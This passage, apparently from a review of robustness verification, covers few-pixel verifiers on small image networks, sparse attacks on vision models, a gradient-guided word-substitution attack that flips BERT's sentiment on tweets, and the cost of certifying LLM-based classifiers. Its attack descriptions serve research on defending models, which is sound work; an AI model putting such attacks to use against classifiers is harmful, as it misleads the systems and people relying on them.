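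Few-pixel verifiers can still handle only small networks. The largest in the FocusBranch tests had 34,688 neurons, and Deng and colleagues tested it on only ten images of digits, with up to three changed pixels. They also tested one CIFAR-10 network on ten colour photographs, also with three changed pixels. It classified nine correctly, known attacks fooled it on four of those, and FocusBranch verified four of the remaining five, taking an average of 302 seconds each.

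Results for larger robustly trained vision models are mostly upper limits on robustness, and these depend heavily on the attack. In the 2026 tests described earlier, two models trained to resist sparse-PGD did far better against that attack than against a random search. Another kind of certificate comes from hiding most of the pixels and combining the classifier's outputs over many such partial images. Deng and colleagues note that this method gives strong guarantees but makes classification much slower.

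Much recent work on text still attacks BERT. In *Breaking BERT*, Subedi, Shah and colleagues (2025) adapt TextFooler to tweets by ranking words with gradients, and try to get negative tweets classified as positive. They cite the estimate by Hauser and colleagues that most such attacks change the meaning of the text, so the success rate of this kind of attack is evidence about synonyms only if the altered tweets have been rated for changes in meaning.

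None of the certified results above are for classifiers built on large language models. *Confidence Elicitation* attacks such models, but an attack can provide only the upper limit. IBP seems unlikely to provide the lower limit, since its bounds were already too loose to certify BERT in the 2022 tests. Randomized smoothing doesn't need access to the model's parameters, but at 6,600 runs per text, certifying 1,000 reviews would take 6.6 million runs.
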